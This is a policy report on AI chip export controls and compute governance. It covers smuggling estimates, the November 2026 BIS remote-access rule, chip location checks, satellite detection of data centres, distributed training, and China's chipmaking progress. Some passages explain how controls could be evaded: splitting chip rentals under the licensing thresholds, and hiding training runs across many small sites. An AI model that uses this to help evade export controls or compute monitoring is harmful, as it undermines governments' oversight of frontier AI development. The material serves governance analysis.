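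The result depends mostly on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody can measure directly. If all the documented chips reached China, prosecutors and journalists have found a little under half of the total at the median estimate, and less than a fifth at the top of the range.

Trade statistics give a partial check on where chips go. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the difference would pay for about 80,000 chips. Some of the difference may reflect legitimate trade, because import statistics usually record where goods were made, while export statistics usually record where they were shipped next.

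SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, but hasn't explained its method. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips, using the power rating of the chip alone. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of the server, at 1.25 kilowatts per H100, it comes to 1.2 million chips, which is within Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis may also be counting chips that arrived in 2026, though.

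Court cases show that the smuggling is large and organised. The Houston company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about seven months, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026) describes two other cases, neither proved in court. Prosecutors accuse the owner of Earthmade Computer of helping to send more than $300 million of servers to China. They also accuse three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of diverting at least $510 million of servers within a few weeks in 2025.

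An intermediary in the Supermicro case bought about $2.5 billion of servers over two years. Treating all those purchases as smuggled would overstate the alleged diversion fivefold. The three cases together total $970 million, or about 24,000 chips at $40,000 each. If each chip counts as one H100, that is less than a tenth of the computing power documented in Epoch AI's evidence.

BIS has few people to look for the rest. At a congressional hearing reported in Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the agency had only 11 officers checking end use overseas. David Peters, who runs BIS's export enforcement, suggested that fines might start at four times the value of an unlawful sale. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), Applied Materials agreed to pay a $252 million fine over machines sent to China, which was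 twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. Higher fines would threaten a large server maker much more than a shell company with no assets.

### Megaspeed and the difference between smuggling and renting

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed faces allegations that it both smuggled restricted chips to China and rented Chinese companies chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. Shilov reports these allegations in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, citing a New York Times investigation.

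Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. By November 2025 its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. At $40,000 per chip, that would be about 115,000 chips. US authorities have been investigating possible export violations since 2024, and Singapore's police have been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

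If chips went to China without a licence, they were smuggled. An inspector could check for this by comparing the chips Megaspeed bought with the ones in its data centres. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to do this kind of inventory.

Even if every chip is in place, the inventory won't show who used them. An investigator needs contracts and usage logs for that. Until November 2026, most companies had good reason to think that renting computing power to Chinese customers was lawful. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service.

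A company whose ultimate parent is in China has needed a licence to buy advanced AI chips since November 2023, wherever it operates. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A cloud company could therefore have bought its chips illegally even if all of them are still in its racks.

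Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025. BIS added the company and six related firms to the Entity List 17 months later, on 23 November 2026. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that officials will by default deny any licence to supply them. One of the six is an Alibaba-owned company that had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary.

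### The November 2026 rule

The BIS rule of 19 November extends chip controls to renting. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of 758 H100s. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

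"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a supplier must obtain the results of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls each one. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

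The duty also continues after delivery, so a data centre that bought its chips lawfully still needs permission before it starts providing restricted access. Data centres that were already providing it when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide case by case, but Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't said what factors it will weigh or what happens if an applicant still has no licence after the 90 days.

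A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, however the customer plans to use them. Buyers that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there are exempt if the sender files the monthly reports. For the United Arab Emirates, most shipments have a presumption of approval, and deals that involve only listed companies need no licence.

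Foundries and packaging companies have to check who designed a chip. A BIS rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), already requires them to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The new rule removes two ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is from China, one of the five newly controlled countries or certain others. It also requires a licence to ship a controlled AI chip anywhere if its designer is neither approved by BIS nor qualified as "authorised". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

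BIS also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. According to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*, that rule would have capped most countries at 790 million TPP through 2027, or nearly 50,000 H100s, and exempted 18 destinations. It would also have controlled the weights of some advanced AI models. The new rule has no country caps and focuses on who uses the chips.

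BIS may not have the legal power to control the renting of chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House has passed a remote-access bill, according to AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it is not law. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already restricted chips sent abroad for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half the computing power. That claim is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. The duties on suppliers look more likely to survive in court than those on data centres, because suppliers do export something.

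The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies can still rent chips there. The threshold also applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, not to a customer's total rentals, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would work for many small jobs but would be awkward for one large training run, because data centres that pool their computing power count as linked.

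### A data centre decides whether it needs a licence

Consider a Japanese company with a data centre in Osaka that contains 1,800 H100s, all lawfully bought. In January 2027 it has four tenants:

| Tenant | H100s | TPP that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore game studio with a Chinese parent | 400 | 6.33 million |
| Japanese AI company training a model for a client in Shenzhen | 300 | 4.75 million |
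| Chinese online shop, for product recommendations only | 200 | 0 |
| Japanese university | 900 | 0 |

The studio counts because of its parent company, and the Japanese AI company because of its client. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule looks through the direct customer to the client. The online shop is exempt as long as its chips run only a commercial recommender system and someone has filed the required information with BIS.

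The total is 11.08 million TPP, so the operator doesn't need a licence yet and can add up to 57 more H100s without one. If the studio asks for another 100, the total rises to 12.67 million, and the operator must get a licence before it agrees. Moving the extra chips to a second site wouldn't remove this requirement if the two sites work as one pool.

Law firms' summaries differ on whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them combined. This report assumes a combined limit, which is the safer reading until BIS clarifies the point.

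The operator should also check the older 2023 rule. The studio uses 22% of the Osaka site, well below half. At a smaller site with 700 H100s, the same 400 chips would be 57% of the total, and BIS would consider the arrangement restricted even though the chips' combined TPP is far below 12 million. If the data centre were in Malaysia, its next delivery of chips would need a licence even with no Chinese tenants, unless the company had a US headquarters or parent.

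### What the chips could report themselves

All of this relies on paperwork. A location check would instead test roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds puts a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ 200 × *t* / 2 km

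If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away. It could be in Malaysia but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

Nvidia announced software in December 2025 that can report the location of a customer's chips, but installing it is optional, and a smuggler would leave it out. If checks were compulsory, a smuggled chip would fail them or stop responding. Investigators would then have a reason to visit the last known owner, and suppliers would have a reason to stop selling to that owner, though this wouldn't recover the chip. Location checks wouldn't stop barred customers from renting chips remotely, because the chips would still be where they should be.

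Other mechanisms try to measure what chips are doing. Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable", which requires at least a working prototype, to "speculative". Four of them are especially relevant to chips after sale:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Deployable now | Each covers only one provider |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Customers can divide their work among providers |
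| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Deployable now if the operator cooperates | 95% accurate in tests, but unproven against deliberate disguise |
| Meters on the chip that count its operations | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent. A stronger design would put the chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out, though nobody has published how much this would slow the chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. If work began in January 2027, they would be in wide use between mid-2032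 and early 2035.

None of these mechanisms would reliably stop a state that has the chips in its own laboratories. It could try to extract the secret key or alter the hardware, and it could order a local cloud company to falsify its records. Ansari therefore recommends tamper evidence, which aims to make interference visible, rather than trying to make chips tamper-proof. This follows the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. However, evidence of tampering is useful only if an inspector gets to see it. Malaysia or Singapore could agree to inspections, but a government that had deliberately bought smuggled chips would have strong reasons to refuse.

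### Privacy, security and the bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips. It is still a bill. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* predicts that the industry will resist it because building the checks into chips would be costly and complex.

Buyers also object that detailed location reports could reveal where a company keeps its most valuable computers and when it expands. A check that reports only the country would reveal much less and be enough to detect most smuggling to China.

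Security is a harder problem, because attackers could target any channel used to check a chip from outside. The risk is much greater if the same channel can also switch the chip off, since one stolen key might then shut down thousands of machines. Checking a chip's location doesn't require the ability to switch it off, and a law could mandate location checks while banning remote shutoff.

Foreign customers might still doubt that the switch was absent. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown risks in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. If the law required location checks, buyers would find such denials harder to believe, even in friendly countries. Publishing the design and letting independent laboratories test it would help. Limiting the requirement to places with a high risk of diversion would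 also help, but chips sold elsewhere without the check could then be resold into those places.

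## Finding and counting data centres

A government that loses track of a chip shipment can still look for the building where the chips ended up. Researchers with no special access already find and measure many of the largest AI data centres, though small ones are much harder to find.

### What gives a large site away

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the owner has to remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its public database of AI data centres therefore starts with cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the hall. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, while in China it is often inside its own building. A large flat-roofed building with only lorries and loading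 bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Construction is easier to follow than operation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers ten metres, can show cleared land and new buildings. Sharper commercial images can show the foundations, and sometimes the planned rows of racks, before the roof hides them. The amount of warning varies. At Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, 20 months passed between land clearing and the first working building. SpaceXAI took less than eight months at Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, where it started with an existing building.

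A finished building gives fewer clues. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of operations at the Horinger site from parked cars and from the coloured smears that moving fans leave in satellite images. Water vapour above the cooling towers later suggested that the first building was still running. Thermal images might also help. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but the Federation of American Scientists lists its use on data centres as future work.

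Permits supply much of the information missing from images. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators. The permit lists the number and size of the generators and often includes blueprints and the owner's name. Tax agreements, utility announcements and company filings on chip purchases provide further details.

Images can also show whether companies' announcements are accurate. In April 2025 the developer Khazna said the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

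All these methods work much better on a known site than on an unknown one. Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from an announcement, a news report or an existing database. When it read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like Amazon's in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large sites without prior information. A secret site would have no press coverage, so Epoch AI's success in the United States is weak evidence that these methods would find a site a government was trying to hide.

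### From cooling units to megawatts

Epoch AI's main estimate uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity for the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

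The model estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. For one Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, it estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 212 megawatts. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would be between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

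For Colossus 2, Epoch AI could combine images with a company filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts. The filing gave 210 megawatts for the first cluster, which Epoch AI takes to mean the AI servers alone. Other IT equipment adds 14%, for a total of 239 megawatts. By June 2026, later phases had brought the servers to at least 830 megawatts:

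830 × 1.14 = 946 megawatts

The cooling equipment looked sufficient for about 850 megawatts of IT power, and the power supply for about 900. Both estimates are 5–10% below the 946-megawatt figure, which therefore seems to rest mainly on the company's own statement. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for the site to 1,246 megawatts.

Going by product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it, but the group had tuned the model partly on those cases. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. For an estimate of 946 megawatts, that means a range of 676 to 1,324. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts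 and Colossus 2 at 946 in early November, but with errors this large, either could have been the bigger site.

Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Converting power to computing capacity also requires guessing which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that in November 2026 the group cut its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Its power estimate barely moved, from 199 to 197 megawatts, but it had changed the assumed mix of chips, which now includes 83,600 Nvidia H20s.

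### What an analyst can see at each size

The chillers at Colossus 2 handled about 1.65 megawatts each, which gives a rough idea of how much cooling equipment other sites would need.

| | About 1 MW | 100 MW | 946 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 750 H100s | About 80,000 H100s | 1.1 million H100-equivalents |
| Chillers needed, if all of this type | 1 | About 60 | About 570 |
| Space | Part of an existing building | A large purpose-built hall | Several halls |
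| Power supply | Possibly the building's own | Usually a substation | More than San Diego's average demand |
| Signals that survive | Electricity bills, chip invoices, some heat | Cooling, generators, construction, permits | All of these, plus a large power plant or grid connection |
| Could it pass for an ordinary building? | Yes | Probably not, once someone looks | No |

A site with 750 H100s has no distinctive appearance, because many office blocks also have a chiller on the roof. Satellite images are therefore no help in enforcing the BIS threshold for remote access, which is set at about this number of chips. The site's electricity use would be unusually steady day and night, but so is a cold store's.

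A site of 10 or 20 megawatts is harder to disguise as an office but can still pass for a factory or an ordinary data centre. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists an xAI installation in Atlanta with computing capacity equal to about 11,000 H100s and only 17 megawatts of power. It appears to be at a site run by QTS, a commercial data-centre company, where an image would show the building but not which tenant had AI chips.

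The Federation of American Scientists limits its guide to sites of at least 50–100 megawatts. Below about 10 megawatts, a careful owner could probably make a site look like any other building. Above 100 megawatts, the owner would have to hide dozens of cooling units. Amazon's standard design is one exception, with no obvious fans outside even though one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

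### Where the known sites are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compiles public data on about 500 systems. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. Companies' share of performance had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%. The data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though Pilz and colleagues think the national shares are broadly representative.

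Epoch AI's newer database covers more of the total. In December 2026 it had 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The five largest sites, all in the United States, have 4.4 gigawatts, which is 28% of the power in the database. Texas has 15 of the sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. Outside the United States, the database includes sites in Malaysia and China. The database is a poor guide to national shares because Epoch AI has covered the United States most thoroughly and accepts smaller sites elsewhere.

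Most of the missing half is probably not secret. Epoch AI leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, and many sites under 100 megawatts have attracted little attention. A government with access to sales records and electricity accounts could find many of them quickly.

Chinese sites are easier to see than their computing capacity would suggest. Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity that Colossus 2 had at 946 megawatts, but 18% of the electrical power. It needs about 2.1 kilowatts for the equivalent of one H100, compared with 0.85 at Colossus 2. Export controls have kept China on less efficient chips, which has made its AI data centres larger and hotter for the same output.

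Military sites are harder to monitor. Barnett warns that states may hold many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to include them in any tracking. Many bases already have fences, generators and a large power supply, so a new hall with extra cooling may attract little notice. Even if a satellite records it, foreign analysts can't easily tell whether the computers inside are training a model or processing radar data.

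### Electricity as a control point

A government can slow the construction of AI data centres on its own territory by refusing to connect them to the grid. Long connection queues already have this effect, though that is not their purpose. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, American requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process.

Companies with enough money can avoid the queue by generating their own power. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation. In January 2026, Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) described multi-gigawatt AI campuses whose developers plan to build and run their own off-grid supply. These projects depend instead on gas turbines and transformers, which also have long waiting times. Governments could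 restrict exports of that equipment, but China makes its own transformers, and a ban would hurt ordinary power users in every country it covered.

Local permits can be surprisingly effective. Permits were available for 15 temporary gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis, run by xAI (now SpaceXAI), but an aerial survey in spring 2025 found 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The limit worked only because someone paid for the aerial survey. For Colossus 2, the company put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

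Utilities, local authorities and national energy regulators are the main users of these controls, and few of them have any reason to know which chips a customer owns. The controls are also blunt, because a cap on grid connections affects a hospital's records system as much as a cluster training a frontier model. Such a cap does not affect chips that are already running.

Reporting duties are more selective because they combine electricity data with AI-specific information. Malaysia's new disclosure rule, for example, would let officials compare GPU imports with power use. If an operator declares 5,000 H100s, the chips need at most 8.75 megawatts, at 1.25 kilowatts each and a peak PUE of 1.4. A meter reading of 14 megawatts would give an inspector a reason to visit, because the other 5.25 megawatts could be powering 3,000 undeclared H100s, although it could also be powering a large number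 of ordinary servers.

Smaller discrepancies would be easy to miss. Data centres typically average 60–80% of their power capacity, so a reading of 8.75 megawatts could come from 5,000 chips running at full power or 6,250 at 80%.

Grid operators could ask for such reports in return for a faster connection. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they agreed to cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. A developer who wants that power has a strong incentive to accept a reporting condition as well.

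### Training a model across several sites

If no single place has enough electricity, a company can train one model in several places at once. In data parallelism, each site holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the data. After every step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the weights, average them and continue with identical weights.

Epoch AI estimated what it would take to spread a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each training step would last about five seconds. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and exchanging the updates for a model with 72 trillion weights would take about 220 milliseconds in all, so training would be less than 5% slower. The network would cost $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Companies have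 already used smaller versions of the method. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two sites 1,000 km apart.

Such a run would still be easy to detect, because each of the 23 sites would use at least 300 megawatts. The new fibre might be another clue, though *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large cloud companies could use the many unused cables already in the ground.

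Hiding a run would take much smaller sites that can manage with ordinary internet connections. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, makes this more practical. Each cluster trains alone for up to 500 steps and then shares only its total change:

Δ = average over all clusters of (weights at the start − weights now)

A second update rule uses Δ to adjust the shared model, and every cluster continues training from the result. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, each change takes four bits to send, and a step lasts five seconds. Each cluster then sends 4 trillion bits every 42 minutes, an average of 1.6 gigabits per second, which fits easily within a 10-gigabit business connection. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious transfers, but transfers at this rate would be hard to tell from ordinary backups.

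In the original DiLoCo, the clusters had to wait for one another, so one failure could halt them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes the wait. A central program collects updates from whichever clusters are ready, provided there are enough, and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, 16 separate clusters achieved 86% of their potential useful work, compared with 40% for a single cluster. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. The experiment shows that the method tolerates failures at huge scale, but the team used only on the order of a thousand physical chips and did not demonstrate training a huge model.

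Splitting a run also wastes computing power. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one cluster to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, using 100 clusters would be equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 2.5. A hundred hidden sites with 758 H100s each, running at 30% of their rated speed, could then match a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. The 2023 US order required reports on runs above that size, which is roughly a fifth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. The 2.5 figure extrapolates far beyond eight clusters, so the real penalty could be much larger.

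By the end of 2025, nobody had publicly come close to training a model on the scale of the leading ones over the internet. The largest models that groups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained this way used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. Their runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the groups are unlikely to gather enough chips to sustain that growth. This is reassuring about volunteers and start-ups but much less so about a state, which could buy the chips or take them from its own companies.

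Renting chips from several cloud companies, with each rental below the reporting threshold, also becomes more useful if the chips can all work on one training run. Ansari calls this "compute structuring", after the way money launderers split up bank deposits. He warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. He also cites Mueller's more sceptical view that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computing infrastructure in general.

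Mueller's argument is too strong for now. The leading companies still prefer giant campuses, because a single site is simpler to run and suits every training method. And a network of 100 hidden sites would still need about 76,000 H100s, nearly all of which TSMC would have to make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory in preference to searching for secret data centres.

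## Estimating how long the advantage will last

Tracking chips from the factory works only while the factories are in a few cooperative countries. China is trying hardest to change that. Its progress varies so much across the stages of the supply chain that an estimate for each stage is more useful than one date for the whole chain.

An estimate needs four things: the substitute a country could use, its present output and quality, how fast that output is growing, and how fast the leading suppliers are moving. The last is the easiest to forget. If a producer's output grows by a factor *g* each year and world supply by a factor *w*, then:

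share after *n* years = share now × (*g* / *w*)ⁿ

Suppose a producer has 5% of the world's AI computing supply and doubles its output every year, while world supply grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly its pace since 2024. After three years its share is:

5% × (2 / 2.5)³ = 2.6%

The producer now makes eight times as much computing power as before, but its share has fallen by about half. It is further behind the leaders, yet much better able to do any task that needs a fixed amount of computing. It would have to quadruple its output every year to reach a 20% share in three years.

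### Immersion machines

In July 2026, news broke that China had started producing its own immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* names the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company set up in 2023. The company has absorbed teams from SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, and Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 ASML sold in 2025. Its planned first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

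DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered the first five machines and that fabs were testing them. Other reports at the time said only that Aishengna would deliver them during the year. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and James attributes the low output in 2026 to delays at the Japanese suppliers. Japan could set back the 2027 plan by restricting exports of these parts.

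Nobody has published the speed or alignment accuracy of Yuliangsheng's machine. ASML's best immersion model exposes 330 wafers an hour and aligns layers to within 2.5 nm. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'* compares Yuliangsheng's design with ASML's NXT:1950i, a 2008 machine for 32 nm-class chips.

The machines' accuracy matters more than their number, because making AI chips takes so few of them. By the earlier estimate, nine ASML machines running continuously could process 18,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. If the 25 Chinese machines planned by the end of 2027 each did a quarter as much work, they could process about 12,500 a month. That would be enough for roughly 2 million Huawei AI chips a year, even at a 20% yield. But this estimate assumes that the Chinese machines can align patterns accurately enough for multiple patterning at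 7 nm, which nobody has shown.

ASML is also expanding. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that it plans to raise immersion capacity by 30% in 2027 and may add another 30% in 2028. Those increases would take it from about 130 machines in 2026 to roughly 170 in 2027 and 220 in 2028. If both companies meet their plans, Aishengna's output will rise from 4% of ASML's to 12% in a year.

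### EUV light sources

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled a prototype EUV light source in October 2026. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it produces 15 watts, while James puts ASML's production sources at roughly 600 watts. Langdao Silex says that 90% of the components are Chinese and promises a commercial product within three to five years.

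ASML's history makes that promise more plausible, at least for the light source. ASML raised its source's power from one watt in 2010 to 250 watts in 2018, doubling it about once a year. At that pace, Langdao Silex would get from 15 watts to 250 in about four years. It would also have to keep the source stable for long periods, and someone would still have to build the mirrors, the stages and the rest of the machine.

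Other Chinese groups are working on the same problem. James reports that a team at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method. Lin Nan's team converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, but a commercial source needs roughly 5.5%. The prototype in Shenzhen had still not exposed a wafer by August 2026.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) gives two reasons to discount such announcements. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggests that China may want to convince Washington that US controls are futile. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-backed projects need results to show their funders.

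### Etching, logic and memory

Chinese toolmakers have advanced furthest outside lithography. According to James, they accounted for 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025. Their share was more than 40% in etching and deposition, 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography. Most of the lithography machines were for older chips and packaging. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, now ranks fifth in the world by sales.

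The Chinese government has guaranteed domestic toolmakers more customers. Since the end of 2025, Chinese fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic suppliers. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment will rise from $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028. If the domestic share rose from 35% to 50% over the same period, Chinese toolmakers' domestic sales would almost double, from about $16 billion to $30 billion.

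SMIC can already make 7 nm-class chips, but they are well behind those of the leading chipmakers. A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, made on SMIC's N+3 process, found it significantly less efficient than its global rivals (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). SemiAnalysis judged that the Pro version performed like a three-year-old flagship Android phone (cited in Kwang and Lee, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*).

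SMIC's capacity is also limited. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that this is a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than design. The production estimates for Huawei suggest that the bottleneck is memory instead. Both could be right if Huawei gets most of the wafers and the other designers compete for the rest.

CXMT is moving from samples to limited production of HBM. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported in October 2026 that the company expected to start making HBM3E within two months, with yields of 20–30%. SK hynix's yield is about 70%, so CXMT would need 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's previous generation, while the leaders are already selling HBM4.

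Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 240,000 AI chips with Chinese HBM in 2026. That looks high, because Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* finds that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, although Huawei ships memory of its own design and hasn't named the manufacturer.

But HBM is also where China could catch up fastest. CXMT made $19.6 billion of profit in the first nine months of 2026. Its three fabs can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and its expansion plans would take its total monthly capacity past 600,000. Raising its HBM yield from 25% to 50% would double its HBM output from the same number of wafers.

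More memory would let Huawei make more of the chips it has planned. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) says the Ascend 960 will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule and with doubled performance, followed by the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. If "doubled" means twice the performance of the Ascend 950, the 960 will roughly match one Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's Rubin, already on sale, has almost nine times the H100's performance.

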